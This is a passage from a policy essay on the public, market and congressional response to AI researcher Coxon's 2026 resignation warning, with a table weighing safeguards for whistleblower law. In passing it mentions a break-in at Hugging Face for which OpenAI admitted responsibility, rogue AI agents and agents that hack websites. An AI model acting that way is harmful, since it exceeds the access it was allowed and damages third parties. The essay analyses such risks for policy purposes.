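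Opinion polls don't show a sudden rise in fear of AI. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in an October 2025 YouGov survey, 53% of Americans already thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that a poll taken on 13 to 15 September 2026, which asked a different question, found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. With 1,277 respondents, that rise could be chance. In the same poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development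 but not to stop it.

The stock market fell on Monday 14 September, six days after Coxon resigned. On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress. Sam Altman had agreed and said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) links the fall to the executives' statements, and The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* mentions Coxon only as background. The executives' statements are a plausible cause, because a slowdown would directly reduce spending on chips.

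Investors did not sell everything connected with AI. An index of chip shares fell 5.9% on its worst day since July, while Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta each gained more than 2%, according to Reporter.gr's *Ακάθεκτο το «τρένο» της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης στη Wall Street*. CMC Markets' *Postponing the AI apocalypse* reports that shares in the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike each rose 13%. Investors seem to have moved money from companies that a slowdown would hurt to companies that might gain from one or from fear of cyberattacks.

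Much of the activity in Congress began before Coxon spoke. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing advanced models on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in at Hugging Face, and that two representatives introduced a "kill switch" bill two days later. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligent AI on 3 September. Another bill, on rogue AI agents, came the day after Coxon resigned, but its sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

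Coxon's warning added urgency to these efforts. Representative Lori Trahan responded to it directly and told Congress to start with her FRONTIER Act, as finanzen.at's *KI vor dem Börsenstart* (2026) reports. A week after Coxon resigned, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill. However, the part of their letter quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) is about agents that hack websites. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that legislators couldn't rush, and the House recessed until after the November elections without passing any of these bills.

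President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". He also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference, and told the audience over the loudspeaker that AI was not going to take over.

No one can say exactly how much of this Coxon caused. He probably caused most of the sudden public attention in the first few days. He may also have encouraged the executives to speak, but they had other reasons, including the summer's break-ins and the July petition by more than 1,000 AI company staff. OpenAI's chief scientist had published his own warning in early September.

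Many people were alarmed, but "panic" is a poor description of what followed, because there was no rush to flee, no general sale of AI shares and no hasty law. The evidence on private distress is weaker, because pollsters asked people what they believed about AI, and the answers don't show how many were distressed. Whether the alarm was needless depends on whether Coxon was right, which nobody yet knows.

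His warning may still do harm if it proves to be a false alarm. He told The Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. If that hasn't happened by then, people may be less inclined to listen to the next employee, even if she has test results and not just a forecast like his. Ghaffary notes that people had often dismissed earlier predictions of this kind as marketing.

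The attention also had some use. On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council, where officials from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta answered questions under oath. The first three had agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’ in NYC hearing* (2026). The council's Speaker, Julie Menin, concluded that none of the four could quantify the risk of a catastrophe.

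Coxon's case is a weak argument against a statute like S. 1792. He had already resigned, he went to the public, and he offered a forecast rather than evidence of a particular defect, so the bill would not have protected his posts. Rejecting it would not prevent another case like his. Someone who mainly fears public alarm has a reason to support protected reports to officials, since they would give an employee who knows of a specific fault an alternative to going public. Such a channel would have been less useful to Coxon, who wanted the whole industry to change course.

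### What each safeguard would lose

Legislators can reduce most of these costs, but every safeguard also blocks or discourages some warnings that people need to hear.

| Cost | Safeguard | Warnings it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Public alarm | Private recipients first | Urgent warnings, and those that officials ignore |
| False alarms | Reasonable belief, then private expert review | Correct hunches without evidence, and true warnings that reviewers reject |
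| Harm to a blameless company | A chance for the company to correct errors before publication | Warnings that a dishonest company uses the time to bury |
| Leaks | Limits on detail | Warnings that nobody will believe without the secret evidence |
| Distrust among colleagues | A clear list of recipients, with no general freedom to publish | Warnings that only public pressure would make a company act on |
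| Misuse | Penalties for knowing falsehood | True warnings from employees who fear an accusation of lying |

Sending reports to private recipients first would do the most good, because it would limit public alarm, false alarms, harm to companies and leaks. It works badly if the recipient is slow or sides with the company. An exception for urgent dangers, like the one in the EU Directive, would prevent some warnings from being lost this way, though employees who misjudge the urgency would also use it.

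Penalties for knowingly false reports need the most careful drafting. An employee who lies already fails the reasonable belief test and loses her protection. An added fine might deter a few more liars, but a company could also use it to threaten an honest employee. If the San Francisco researcher had trusted a faulty script, the company might claim she must have known her report was false. The law should therefore require proof that she actually knew.

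The invented figures from the 200 releases show what a badly drafted penalty could do. Suppose it made staff so cautious that they warned about only 60% of the dangerous releases and 5% of the safe ones:

True warnings: 60% × 10 = 6

False warnings: 5% × 190 = 9.5

Share of warnings that are right: 6 ÷ 15.5 ≈ 39%

The penalty would halve the number of false alarms, but it would also prevent 2 of the 8 true warnings, and most of the remaining warnings would still be false. The private review would lose only 0.8 of a true warning and leave about 2 false ones. On these numbers, it is better to let employees report freely in private and check what they say than to deter them from reporting.
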